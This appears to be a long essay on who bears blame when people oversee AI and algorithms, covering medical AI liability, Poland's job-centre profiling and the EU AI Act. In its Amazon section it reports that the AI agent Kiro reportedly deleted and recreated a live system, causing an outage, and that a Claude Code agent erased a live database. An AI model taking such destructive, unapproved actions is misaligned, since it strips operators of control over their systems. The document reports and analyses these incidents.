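Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each voluntarily accept some moral responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. They prefer this to accounts that place all of it on one person. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a harmful AI result, and another 41 per cent wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

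American medical organisations disagree too. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, objected when the Federation of State Medical Boards issued principles for AI. Law360 quotes the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld as saying that the principles make the physician solely liable for harm. He told TechNation that liability should go to whoever is best able to reduce the risk, often the developer or the buyer. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly.

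Sharing responsibility works well for compensation. An insurer can charge the hospital and the company according to how much risk each creates, and the patient needn't wait to be paid while they argue. It works less well for explanations, because three parties may give the patient partial explanations that together leave him with nothing he can use. Sharing responsibility also doesn't reduce anyone's fault, just as it wouldn't have reduced Vasquez's or Uber's.

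The word "voluntarily" is also a problem, because a hospital that asks its radiologists to share responsibility for a tool it has already bought is in a strong position to get them to agree. The company and the hospital should commit first, since they decided to sell the tool and to use it. If they do, shared responsibility seems fairer than making the clinician the default defendant, because each party answers for what it controlled.

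Some medical AI now works without a clinician. According to a resolution in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), the company Doctronic can let its AI renew prescriptions independently in a Utah pilot. The AMA's existing policy is that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures, and carry insurance for it. If a company can accept liability when no doctor is involved, a doctor's involvement is a weak reason to exempt it entirely.

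### Permission to say no

NHS guidance in England leaves the final decision to the clinician, so she may override an AI recommendation, and Berz finds no general legal duty to follow one. These rules would help Nadia if a patient sued her, but they would not by themselves stop a manager from marking her down for overriding the tool too often.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a more protective policy. It holds that nobody should penalise physicians for not using AI while standards are still changing, and it opposes hospitals making AI use a condition of taking part. If someone orders doctors to use a system and the order prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA wants whoever gave the order to bear all the resulting liability. This comes close to the principle that a person's lack of choice should count in her favour, with the sensible limit that the order must have prevented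 her from reducing the risk. But the AMA is a professional association, and its policy doesn't bind any employer.

Attempts to turn such protections into American law have mostly stalled. The Right to Override Act, a bill in the US Senate, would protect clinicians who override or challenge AI from losing their jobs or other serious penalties. It would also cover clinicians who are not employees, according to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*. ModernAction's *Right to Override Act* lists the bill as in committee since 9 October 2025, with no vote scheduled. By May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). States were more active, with Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counting more than 280 bills and 29 new laws by mid-2026, many of them about chatbots, insurers and telling patients when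 they are dealing with AI.

California came closest to a broad right to override. Its legislature passed AB 2575, which National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, promoted as a way to let clinicians use their judgement without retaliation. An April version, summarised by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), would have protected workers who overrode a system and workers who followed one their employer had provided or approved. The second protection makes sense, because an employer that tells nurses to trust a system should not then sack them for doing so. But it was drafted so broadly that it might have protected a nurse who gave an absurd and lethal dose on a system's recommendation.

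California already bars defendants in lawsuits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, AB 2575 would also have prevented those who developed, selected or deployed a system from escaping liability because a clinician had failed to override it. The bill would not have excused a careless clinician.

An analysis for the California State Assembly lists hospitals, the state Chamber of Commerce and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, among the bill's opponents. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026).

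If Nadia loses a case in England, her hospital may still pay the damages, because vicarious liability makes it liable for an employee's negligence. But this rule exists to make sure the patient gets his money. It does not indemnify Nadia for her own losses, and it offers her nothing until a court has found her at fault. A clinician who is not an employee may not benefit at all.

Nadia also risks more than having to pay damages. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in a patient's injury often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress or kill themselves. Clinicians often cope by working out what went wrong and changing how they practise, which is much harder if nobody can explain the machine's mistake. A hospital that requires Nadia to use its tool could at least promise to pay for her legal defence, give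 her the tool's records and have the manager who bought it join her when she meets the patient.

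## Officials required to check an algorithm's decisions

An official who checks an algorithm's decisions about welfare seldom has evidence as solid as the older scan or later biopsy that can help a radiologist check her hospital's software. Between May 2014 and June 2019, clerks in Poland's roughly 340 job centres used a program that scored unemployed people and recommended what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the recommendation but very rarely did. If it wrongly shut someone out of help, was the clerk who accepted it to blame?

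### What the Polish program scored

The program sorted people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I, whom the program rated as the most employable, had a narrower choice. Profile III was for those rated as far from the labour market. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about a third of the unemployed were in this group. The regular programmes were closed to them, and job centres hardly ever ran the special ones.

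The scoring was based on 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, on matters such as age, sex and education, from existing records. The clerk asked the other sixteen and chose each answer from a fixed list, which the labour ministry advised clerks not to show to the person they were interviewing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning less employable. It added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work, multiplied these by fixed coefficients and compared the result with cut-off points.

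The ministry had adjusted the formula to produce a split it had chosen in advance, with 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the other two. It later changed the target to 70 per cent in profile II and 15 per cent in each of the others, which by its own estimate affected more than a tenth of the unemployed. No clerk could have corrected for this, because whether someone belonged in profile III depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted there, which an interview could not reveal.

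*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) argues that the program also failed basic methodological standards, because the data were unreliable and the ministry had fitted the formula to its own assumptions. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, but its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk told researchers that when employers turned a man away because he had no address, she ticked "too much competition".

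### Why clerks rarely changed the result

According to ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, clerks altered 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of clerks had altered at least one. Drawing on later research, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of corrections below 4 per cent.

A clerk could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one she had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A message on the screen reminded her that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per clerk. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most fifteen seconds for each of the sixteen questions.

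A low rate of changes doesn't prove that clerks were careless, since a good program would seldom need correcting. The rate also understates the clerks' influence on the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought a woman needed training could enter her answers in a way that put her in profile II, and the log would record that the clerk had agreed with the computer.

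The ministry let clerks accept or change a profile, but made changing it much more burdensome. On Scanlon's account, they therefore have a complaint about the conditions in which they had to choose. The complaint is strongest for mistakes that a clerk had no time to notice. It is weaker if she could see that a profile was plainly wrong and accepted it to avoid writing a few sentences, because the person in front of her stood to lose far more from the mistake than she did from writing them. About half the clerks changed a profile at some point, so doing so was possible.

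The unemployed also depended heavily on the clerk. *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, held that the law did not have to provide a separate appeal against a profile. The minister had argued that people could ask the job centre to profile them again, and that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation nobody had recorded. Without a separate appeal, a careful clerk was often a person's best protection. Her duty to the unemployed was greater as a result, but so was the ministry's duty to give her time and information.

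The Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, and the government abolished profiling the next year.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Poland's arrangement was common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The others tell officials to use their own discretion or require oversight to be "meaningful", without defining the term.

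Green thinks policies that require officials to check an algorithm's decisions have two flaws. First, they assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which most of the evidence contradicts. Second, the ineffective check makes bad algorithms look safe enough to use and shifts the blame from the officials and companies who chose them to the staff who operate them. A rule against solely automated decisions may even encourage an agency to add an overseer who approves everything, because any human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws.

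One of Green's examples comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The companies that made the system also blamed its operators. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigation should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to use the system.

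This seems right, but it doesn't clear the detective. Unlike a Polish clerk with four minutes, a detective can usually look into a suspect before arresting him, and anyone who knew how often the system failed had a strong reason to do so. Disciplining the detective was defensible, but stopping there was not, because the next detective would get the same unreliable matches.

Green also describes a case in which the instructions were confused. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court's reassurance is false. An overseer with such instructions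 can be criticised for relying on the machine if it was wrong and for ignoring it if it was right.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and give evidence that any proposed human check works, and the public would have to approve. Under such a rule, an agency without evidence that people can check the algorithm's decisions would not be allowed to rely on human checks. The agency would also find it hard to justify punishing someone who failed at them.

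### How well people check machines

Recent work supports Green's doubts, though it puts more weight on working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, law and computer science, and cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which overseers failed to notice wrong outputs or to step in effectively. Overseers can also introduce errors. Explanations of how a system reached its answer don't guarantee that people understand it, and productivity targets can reward staff for accepting answers quickly.

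In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) objects that earlier research concentrated on the limits of the human mind. Using the Polish case, she identifies four other influences on an overseer: public policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. These influences affect how much blame the adopter deserves. If people defer to machines only because of how minds work, an adopter can do little except not rely on them. But if people also defer because of caseloads and warning messages, the adopter helped to cause the failure and could have prevented some of it.

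The older studies that Green collects show automation bias in two forms. People fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Like complacency, the bias can persist despite training. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

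But people don't always defer to the algorithm. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Automation bias can't excuse a judge who detains someone in these cases, because she made that decision against the algorithm's recommendation.

People can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of them. He also mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. A Polish clerk could not easily have worked that way, because she had to enter her answers into the program in a few minutes and then respond to its result.

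### Three minutes for each decision

A careful official with a heavy workload can still approve many wrong decisions. In an invented example, Marta reviews an algorithm's recommendations on housing benefit for a city council. She has six hours a day to review 120 of them, or three minutes each. Five per cent are wrong, which makes six a day, and she catches half of those. Over 220 working days, she approves 660 wrong decisions.

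| Share of errors Marta catches | Errors missed per day | Errors missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,320 |
| Half | 3 | 660 |
| Nine in ten | 0.6 | 132 |

If Marta has an even chance of catching each error, she will catch all six on about one day in 64. Her chance of doing so five days running is about one in a billion. Even if she caught nine errors in ten, she would still miss more than two a week.

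She may also reject correct recommendations. If she overrides one in twenty of the 114 correct ones, she adds nearly six errors a day and removes three. Her checks would then increase the council's total errors, even though the council could still blame her for them.

Now suppose the council disciplines Marta whenever one of her approvals turns out to be wrong. She had no way to avoid all 660 errors, even if, as the council could argue, she could have caught any one of them. Had she spent twenty minutes on Mrs Nowak's file, she would have noticed that the algorithm had counted a dead husband's pension as income. But that would have used up the time for six other claimants, and Marta could not know in advance whose file needed it. A rule that punishes her for each miss therefore punishes her for something she had no fair opportunity to avoid.

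She may still be to blame for some individual misses, depending on how she used her three minutes. If the pension was buried on page nineteen and she read the pages most likely to contain an error, she did her job. If she approved the file unopened while booking a holiday, she was at fault, and the 659 other mistakes don't excuse that one. To tell these cases apart, her manager would have to look at how she worked, because an error count would not distinguish them.

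A sensible shop allows for small discrepancies in its cashiers' tills and investigates large or repeated ones. The council might reply that all jobs involve some unavoidable mistakes and that it disciplines cashiers whose tills are short, but it could follow the shop's approach by comparing Marta with colleagues who have similar files and the same time. If she misses twice as many errors as they do, it has a reason to find out why. If she misses about as many, the problem is the three minutes the council chose to allow.

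### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on overseers. As Gaube and colleagues explain, Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties cover the competence, training, authority and support that overseers need.

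Requiring the council to equip Marta for her task is better than merely requiring a human to make the decision, because her misses then raise questions about what the council gave her as well as what she did. But that duty doesn't by itself settle what may happen to Marta. Suppose the council trains her well and lets her reject any recommendation, but allows her only three minutes. A court or regulator might find that the council gave her too little support, but that would leave open whether the council may dismiss her for a miss or whether a claimant may sue her.

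A deployer may treat its own compliance as evidence against the overseer. Once Marta has a training certificate and written authority to say no, the council can say that any mistake must be hers. The council should test whether the check works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that oversight without it may leave the people affected worse off. The council could put a few recommendations it knows to be wrong into Marta's queue each week and count how many she catches. If she and her colleagues catch half, it can't reasonably keep expecting them to catch everything.

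### What an overseer needs

In a 2024 paper, Sterz and co-authors argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough influence over the system to do it. Gaube and colleagues develop this into five practical preconditions, and the Polish clerks met few of them in full.

| Precondition | Polish clerks |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | In part. They heard the person's answers, but the ministry kept the scoring formula secret |
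| The overseer can notice what matters | Seldom. Most interviews soon took four minutes or less |
| The overseer can interpret it correctly | In part. The fixed answers left out common problems, and the law didn't spell out what made a profile right |
| The overseer is able to act | Formally yes, but the log and fear of supervisors discouraged it |
| Stepping in is practical | For a few cases. Each change needed a written justification |

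An overseer who lacks one of these may still deserve blame, because Gaube and colleagues are describing what makes oversight effective, not when blame is fair. For example, they count willingness as part of being able to act. If an overseer can't be bothered to act, the check will fail just as it would if she lacked authority, but we would blame her for being unwilling. It is different if she is unwilling because her supervisor punishes people who disagree with the computer.

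A missing precondition also excuses only the failures it explains. Because the formula was secret, a clerk can be excused for not noticing that it gave too much weight to something, but not for failing to write down what a person told her. Some clerks made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever the program's score. That was the clerks' own decision, and neither the formula nor the time limit forced them to make it. They might have had a decent reason, such as believing that profile III spared a homeless man appointments he could not keep, but they owed him an explanation because they were denying him most of the help the job centre could give.

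So it is easier to defend the more limited claim that blaming an overseer for missing an error is unfair if she lacked something she needed to catch it and the lack was not her own doing. The last condition matters because an overseer can cause the lack herself. If Marta misread a screen after skipping the council training that explained it, her mistake traces back to her own choice, but it traces back to the council if the council cancelled the training to save money.

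By this standard, the Polish clerks were excused for their mistakes except when a person's profile was obviously wrong. They had enough power to help in those cases, but too little time and information to protect everyone else.

### Reporting that the task cannot be done

An overseer who can't do the whole task still owes some care to the people whose cases she handles. Although the council hasn't given Marta enough time, Mrs Nowak's rent matters just as much, and Marta can read the most important page first, slow down when something looks odd and refuse to approve a file she knows to be wrong.

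Marta may also have a duty to report the problem. Gaube and colleagues expect overseers to pass risks they can't deal with to people who can, such as developers or managers. Her reason to report grows with the number of files, because with each approval she tells claimants and the public that a person has checked the decision. If she knows she can't check most of the files properly and keeps signing without telling anyone, she helps create the false sense of security that Green describes. She would be partly at fault for that, even if she were not at fault for missing any particular error.

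She only has to tell her manager that three minutes is too short to read the income documents, and give two or three examples. She doesn't have to prove how many errors get through, which she probably can't know. Her silence is much easier to excuse if she has good reason to expect that she would lose her job for speaking up, as a temporary worker might, than if she is a permanent official backed by a union.

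Polish job centres reported the problem to the ministry. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) describes a ministry survey that 327 of them answered in spring 2016. Of these, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed, and 87.8 per cent thought that the kinds of help allowed for each profile were wrong. Profiling continued for another three years. The replies came from offices, so they don't show which clerks had complained. But after that survey the ministry could hardly claim that it had no warning, or that fixing the system was the clerks' responsibility.

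An overseer who reports a problem is still responsible for what she can do, so Marta would have to keep reading files as carefully as three minutes allowed. But a manager who then leaves the workload unchanged can't fairly blame the next error on Marta's failure to speak up.

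## Amazon engineers and the AI coding tool Kiro

Software engineers understand the systems they oversee far better than the Polish clerks understood theirs, and can often decide how much a machine may do without their approval. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon reportedly let Kiro, an AI agent that the company makes and sells, change a live system on its own, which then went down for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error. The company had pressed its engineers to use Kiro, but they seem to have decided for themselves how closely to watch it.

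### Two accounts of the outage

The system was Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The table compares the newspaper's account, as summarised by GeekWire, with Amazon's rebuttal and later comments.

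| | Financial Times sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Kiro's part | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The same issue could occur with any developer tool or by hand |
| The engineers' part | They let Kiro make changes without human intervention | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls" |
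| A second outage | AI tools had played a part in another one recently | It did not happen at AWS but elsewhere in Amazon |

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon accepts that the engineer was using an AI tool, which it called a coincidence, and had broader permissions than expected.

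According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. This engineer reportedly had wider permissions than lower-ranking colleagues, and AWS treated Kiro as an extension of its operator. Kiro therefore had the engineer's permissions and could make the change without anyone's approval. Amazon did not say in its statement who had set those permissions.

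### How much the engineers chose

Amazon had already narrowed its engineers' choice of tools. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo from that November that steered engineers towards Kiro and said the company did not plan to support more third-party AI coding tools. Teams needed formal approval to use such tools on live products. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, about 1,500 employees backed a call for Amazon to adopt one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code. Jacobs notes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon also reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

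These pressures explain less about the outage than they might seem to. An engineer could meet a weekly target by asking an assistant to write a test, and the reported target did not require anyone to let an agent act freely on a live system. A different tool might not have helped either. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes what happened when an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete, and it erased a live database holding years of course data. Grigorev later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

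Grigorev was right to take the blame, because he was working on his own site and nobody had set him a target. If the Financial Times's sources are correct, the AWS engineers had less say over the tool but also chose to let it act unattended. Amazon says in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro requests authorization by default and that users configure what it may do. So if it did act alone, somebody had probably changed the default or approved its actions in advance.

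Pressure to work faster may still have influenced that decision. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that some of his clients' developers, under strain to deliver, give AI "a bit too much latitude". He was not talking about AWS in particular. Such pressure would lessen an engineer's blame but not remove it, because an experienced engineer knows what a program with access to a live system can destroy.

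The pressure grew after the outage. In 2026 Amazon began tracking how much text each employee's AI tools processed and ranking staff on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to raise their scores. Amazon said it would not use the figures in performance evaluations, but HCAMag quotes an employee as saying, "Managers are looking at it." The rankings came too late to affect anyone's decisions in December, but they would matter to an engineer blamed for a mistake that spring.

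Amazon later relaxed some of this. In May it let staff use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, although it said 83 per cent of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that it also dropped a ranking called Kirorank. By November it had revised its software engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to Bishop's (2026) *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*.

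An engineer who can choose among several tools has less reason to complain about the one she uses. But a manager who judges her by results, without looking at how they came about, could penalize her for an agent's failures no matter how carefully she supervised it.

### What "user error" leaves out

When Amazon says "user error, not AI error", it leaves out its own possible responsibility as the company that built the tool, pressed its staff to use it and decided how permissions would work. Matthias's rule for ordinary machines divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the user, and Amazon is both the manufacturer and the user's employer. It also sells agents like Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the tool.

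Amazon is right that someone with excessive permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. A hospital that finds a broken lock on its medicine cupboard still has to ask why a particular nurse took the wrong bottle. Likewise, if Kiro did choose to delete a live environment to fix a problem, Amazon has to explain that choice as well as the permissions.

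Whether "user error" is a fair description also depends on facts that Amazon has not made public. If Kiro had been entirely optional, with no target and no restrictions on other tools, the engineer would have had no complaint about being pushed towards it. The description would then be only slightly fairer, because the alleged fault lies in how the engineer used Kiro.

It would matter much more if someone else had set the permissions. If an administrator mistakenly gave the engineer a role with too much access, and the engineer had no reason to notice, then it was the administrator who misconfigured the access controls. The engineer would still have to explain why Kiro was running unattended, but might reasonably have believed that it could not delete anything important. If the engineer knew how wide the access was and used it to avoid waiting for approval, it would be fair to blame the engineer,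 no matter who had granted the access.

Compulsory review could make the engineer's position better or worse. If AWS had required a colleague to approve every change to a live system, and the engineer had bypassed the rule, "user error" would be too mild a description. If the colleague had approved the deletion, two people would have had a chance to stop it, and we would have to ask what each of them could see.

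AWS began requiring peer review for access to live systems only after the outage. Adding a safeguard later doesn't prove that it was careless not to have it before. But Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not they use AI. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If this one was foreseeable, the company had as good a chance as the engineer to prevent it, and more time to think about it.

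### Advice from an old wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

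Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

This is fairer because it holds the engineer responsible for following the advice and the company for letting one mistake spread so far. It still leaves out whoever should have updated the wiki. How much to blame the engineer depends on what the tool displayed. If it showed a link to a page that nobody had edited for years, a careful engineer would have been suspicious. If it gave a confident answer with no source, the engineer was more like the fighter pilot with the wrong icon, though probably with more time to check.

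### Signing for an agent's work

Amazon confirms that AWS added peer review for access to live systems, and Jacobs reports that it also gave staff more training in using its AI tools. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers in the retail business now needed a senior engineer to approve any change made with AI, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not need this approval.

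Business Insider, as cited by NDTV, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Both reports of extra review could be partly right, since a rule that covers every change to those systems does not single out people who use AI.

Suppose a company does adopt the disputed rule, and Priya, an invented senior engineer, has to approve her junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. She chose neither the tool nor the changes, but her name is on every change she approves. Having to approve them gives her some control if she can understand, test and refuse each one, but if she doesn't have time to do that, it mainly makes her easier to blame.

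Some faults are hard to find by reading the code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's system. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the database. To catch a fault like that, Priya would have to know the system well or run the code somewhere safe first.

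Many engineers already skip some checks of AI-written code. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96 per cent did not fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

Cost seems to be part of the reason. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave managers documents with planted errors to review. *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (SUCCESS, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the control group asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45 per cent did when it carried a cost. A company that wants Priya to review thoroughly therefore has to make sure that reviewing doesn't set her back, for example on her own projects. Amazon has cut roughly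 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, which makes it harder to spare people for reviews.

The amount of work to review is also growing. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says that one engineer on her team may have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If each agent finished one change an hour, the engineer would have 72 seconds to check each change and no time for anything else. Kam's team relies instead on dividing up the work and writing down its conventions beforehand, so that each agent can run with little interruption.

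An engineer who works this way has real control but exercises it before the agents start, much like the head of a research group who writes her agent's instructions and has to answer for them. A colleague who first sees the work when asked to sign off on it has far less control.

Kam also says that Amazon decides how much scrutiny a decision needs by whether it is a "two-way door", which is easy to undo, or a "one-way door", which is hard to undo. Using this distinction for sign-off could make Priya's job manageable. She could spend an hour on a change that might delete customers' records and let the agents release small, reversible changes without her. If she refused to sign, the change would have to wait, and her manager could not count the delay against her. Under these conditions, it would be fair to blame her for approving a dangerous change without reading it.

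### Managers disagree about who should answer

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times was partly about facts, but business leaders also disagree about who should answer for an AI agent's mistakes in general. Researchers at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, asked more than 1,000 managers, executives, owners and founders who was responsible when an agent made a serious mistake. The answers appear in Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*

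| Who should answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10 per cent |
| Not sure | About 10 per cent |

These answers account for nearly everyone, so at most a few respondents would hold the executives who adopted the agent responsible. Many of the respondents were executives themselves. The survey doesn't establish who deserves blame, and that would vary from case to case anyway, since an employee "using the agent" may have written careless instructions or merely pressed "approve".

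The disagreement is itself unfair to employees. Hart thought people should be able to find out what penalties a course of action might bring before they choose it. An employee whose manager, risk team and executives would each give a different answer can't do that. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, when Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often said they had never considered it. Yet 48 per cent of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. Many companies are therefore asking employees to approve an agent's work before deciding what those employees take responsibility for by approving it.

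Employees may not know whom to complain to either. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34 per cent of top executives surveyed by the consultancy Pearl Meyer said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI.

Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, offers a better rule in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* She says accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for how it works, and an employee who reviews one case is responsible only for the decision she can actually make. At AWS, the engineer would be responsible for leaving Kiro unattended, and whoever designed the permissions would be responsible for letting an agent inherit them without a second approval.

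### Discipline for mistakes with a required tool

In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43 per cent said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed there, warns against assuming that everyone blamed has been disciplined unfairly. She thinks employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee who has had training and knows the policy fails to check the AI's output and sends a client something it made up, even if the company had approved the tool.

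Lapointe distinguishes this from the case of someone who followed the policy, used judgement and double-checked, but still made a mistake. She also advises against automatic penalties, and says an employer should have rules and training in place and investigate the facts before disciplining anyone. Her approach is close to the moral test for negligence, because it depends on what the employee did instead of how bad the result was.

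Rules have to come before punishment, as a case that Leeron Walter of the employee-monitoring company Teramind described to Bloomberg shows. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions caused it to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee owed the company an explanation and might have been careless. But if the retailer had no rule about testing such a system on a few customers first, it could hardly punish the employee for not doing so.

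An employer that requires a tool often sets the pace of work too. Suppose Tom's company makes him use an AI assistant for all his code. Its policy says he must check every line, but his weekly target leaves him time to check about half. If an unchecked line deletes a customer's records, the company can show that he knew the rule and broke it. A fair investigation would also consider who set the target and, as with Marta's three minutes for each file, how Tom used the time he had. If he used it well, the company should change the target before it disciplines him. If he spent it adjusting menu colours and didn't check the code that deletes records, he would deserve a warning, even though he never wanted the assistant.

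## Experiments on whom people blame

If Tom's company investigates the deleted records, a manager will have to judge how much Tom was at fault, and a jury may have to do the same if the customer sues. Elish argued that people tend to blame the human nearest to a failed machine, but her evidence came from a few famous accidents. Psychologists have tested the idea by describing invented accidents to volunteers and changing one detail at a time.

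### When the driver and the car both fail

In the first of five studies by Awad and Levine (2020), 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers, each either a person or a machine. One drove, and the other watched and had to step in if the first made a mistake. In one story, the car is on a safe course until the watcher swerves into a pedestrian. In another, the car is heading for a pedestrian and neither driver does anything. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

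When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine. All five studies found this gap, but its size varied widely.

| Study | Participants compared | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories, new participants | 382 | 17.5 |
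| 3. The car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
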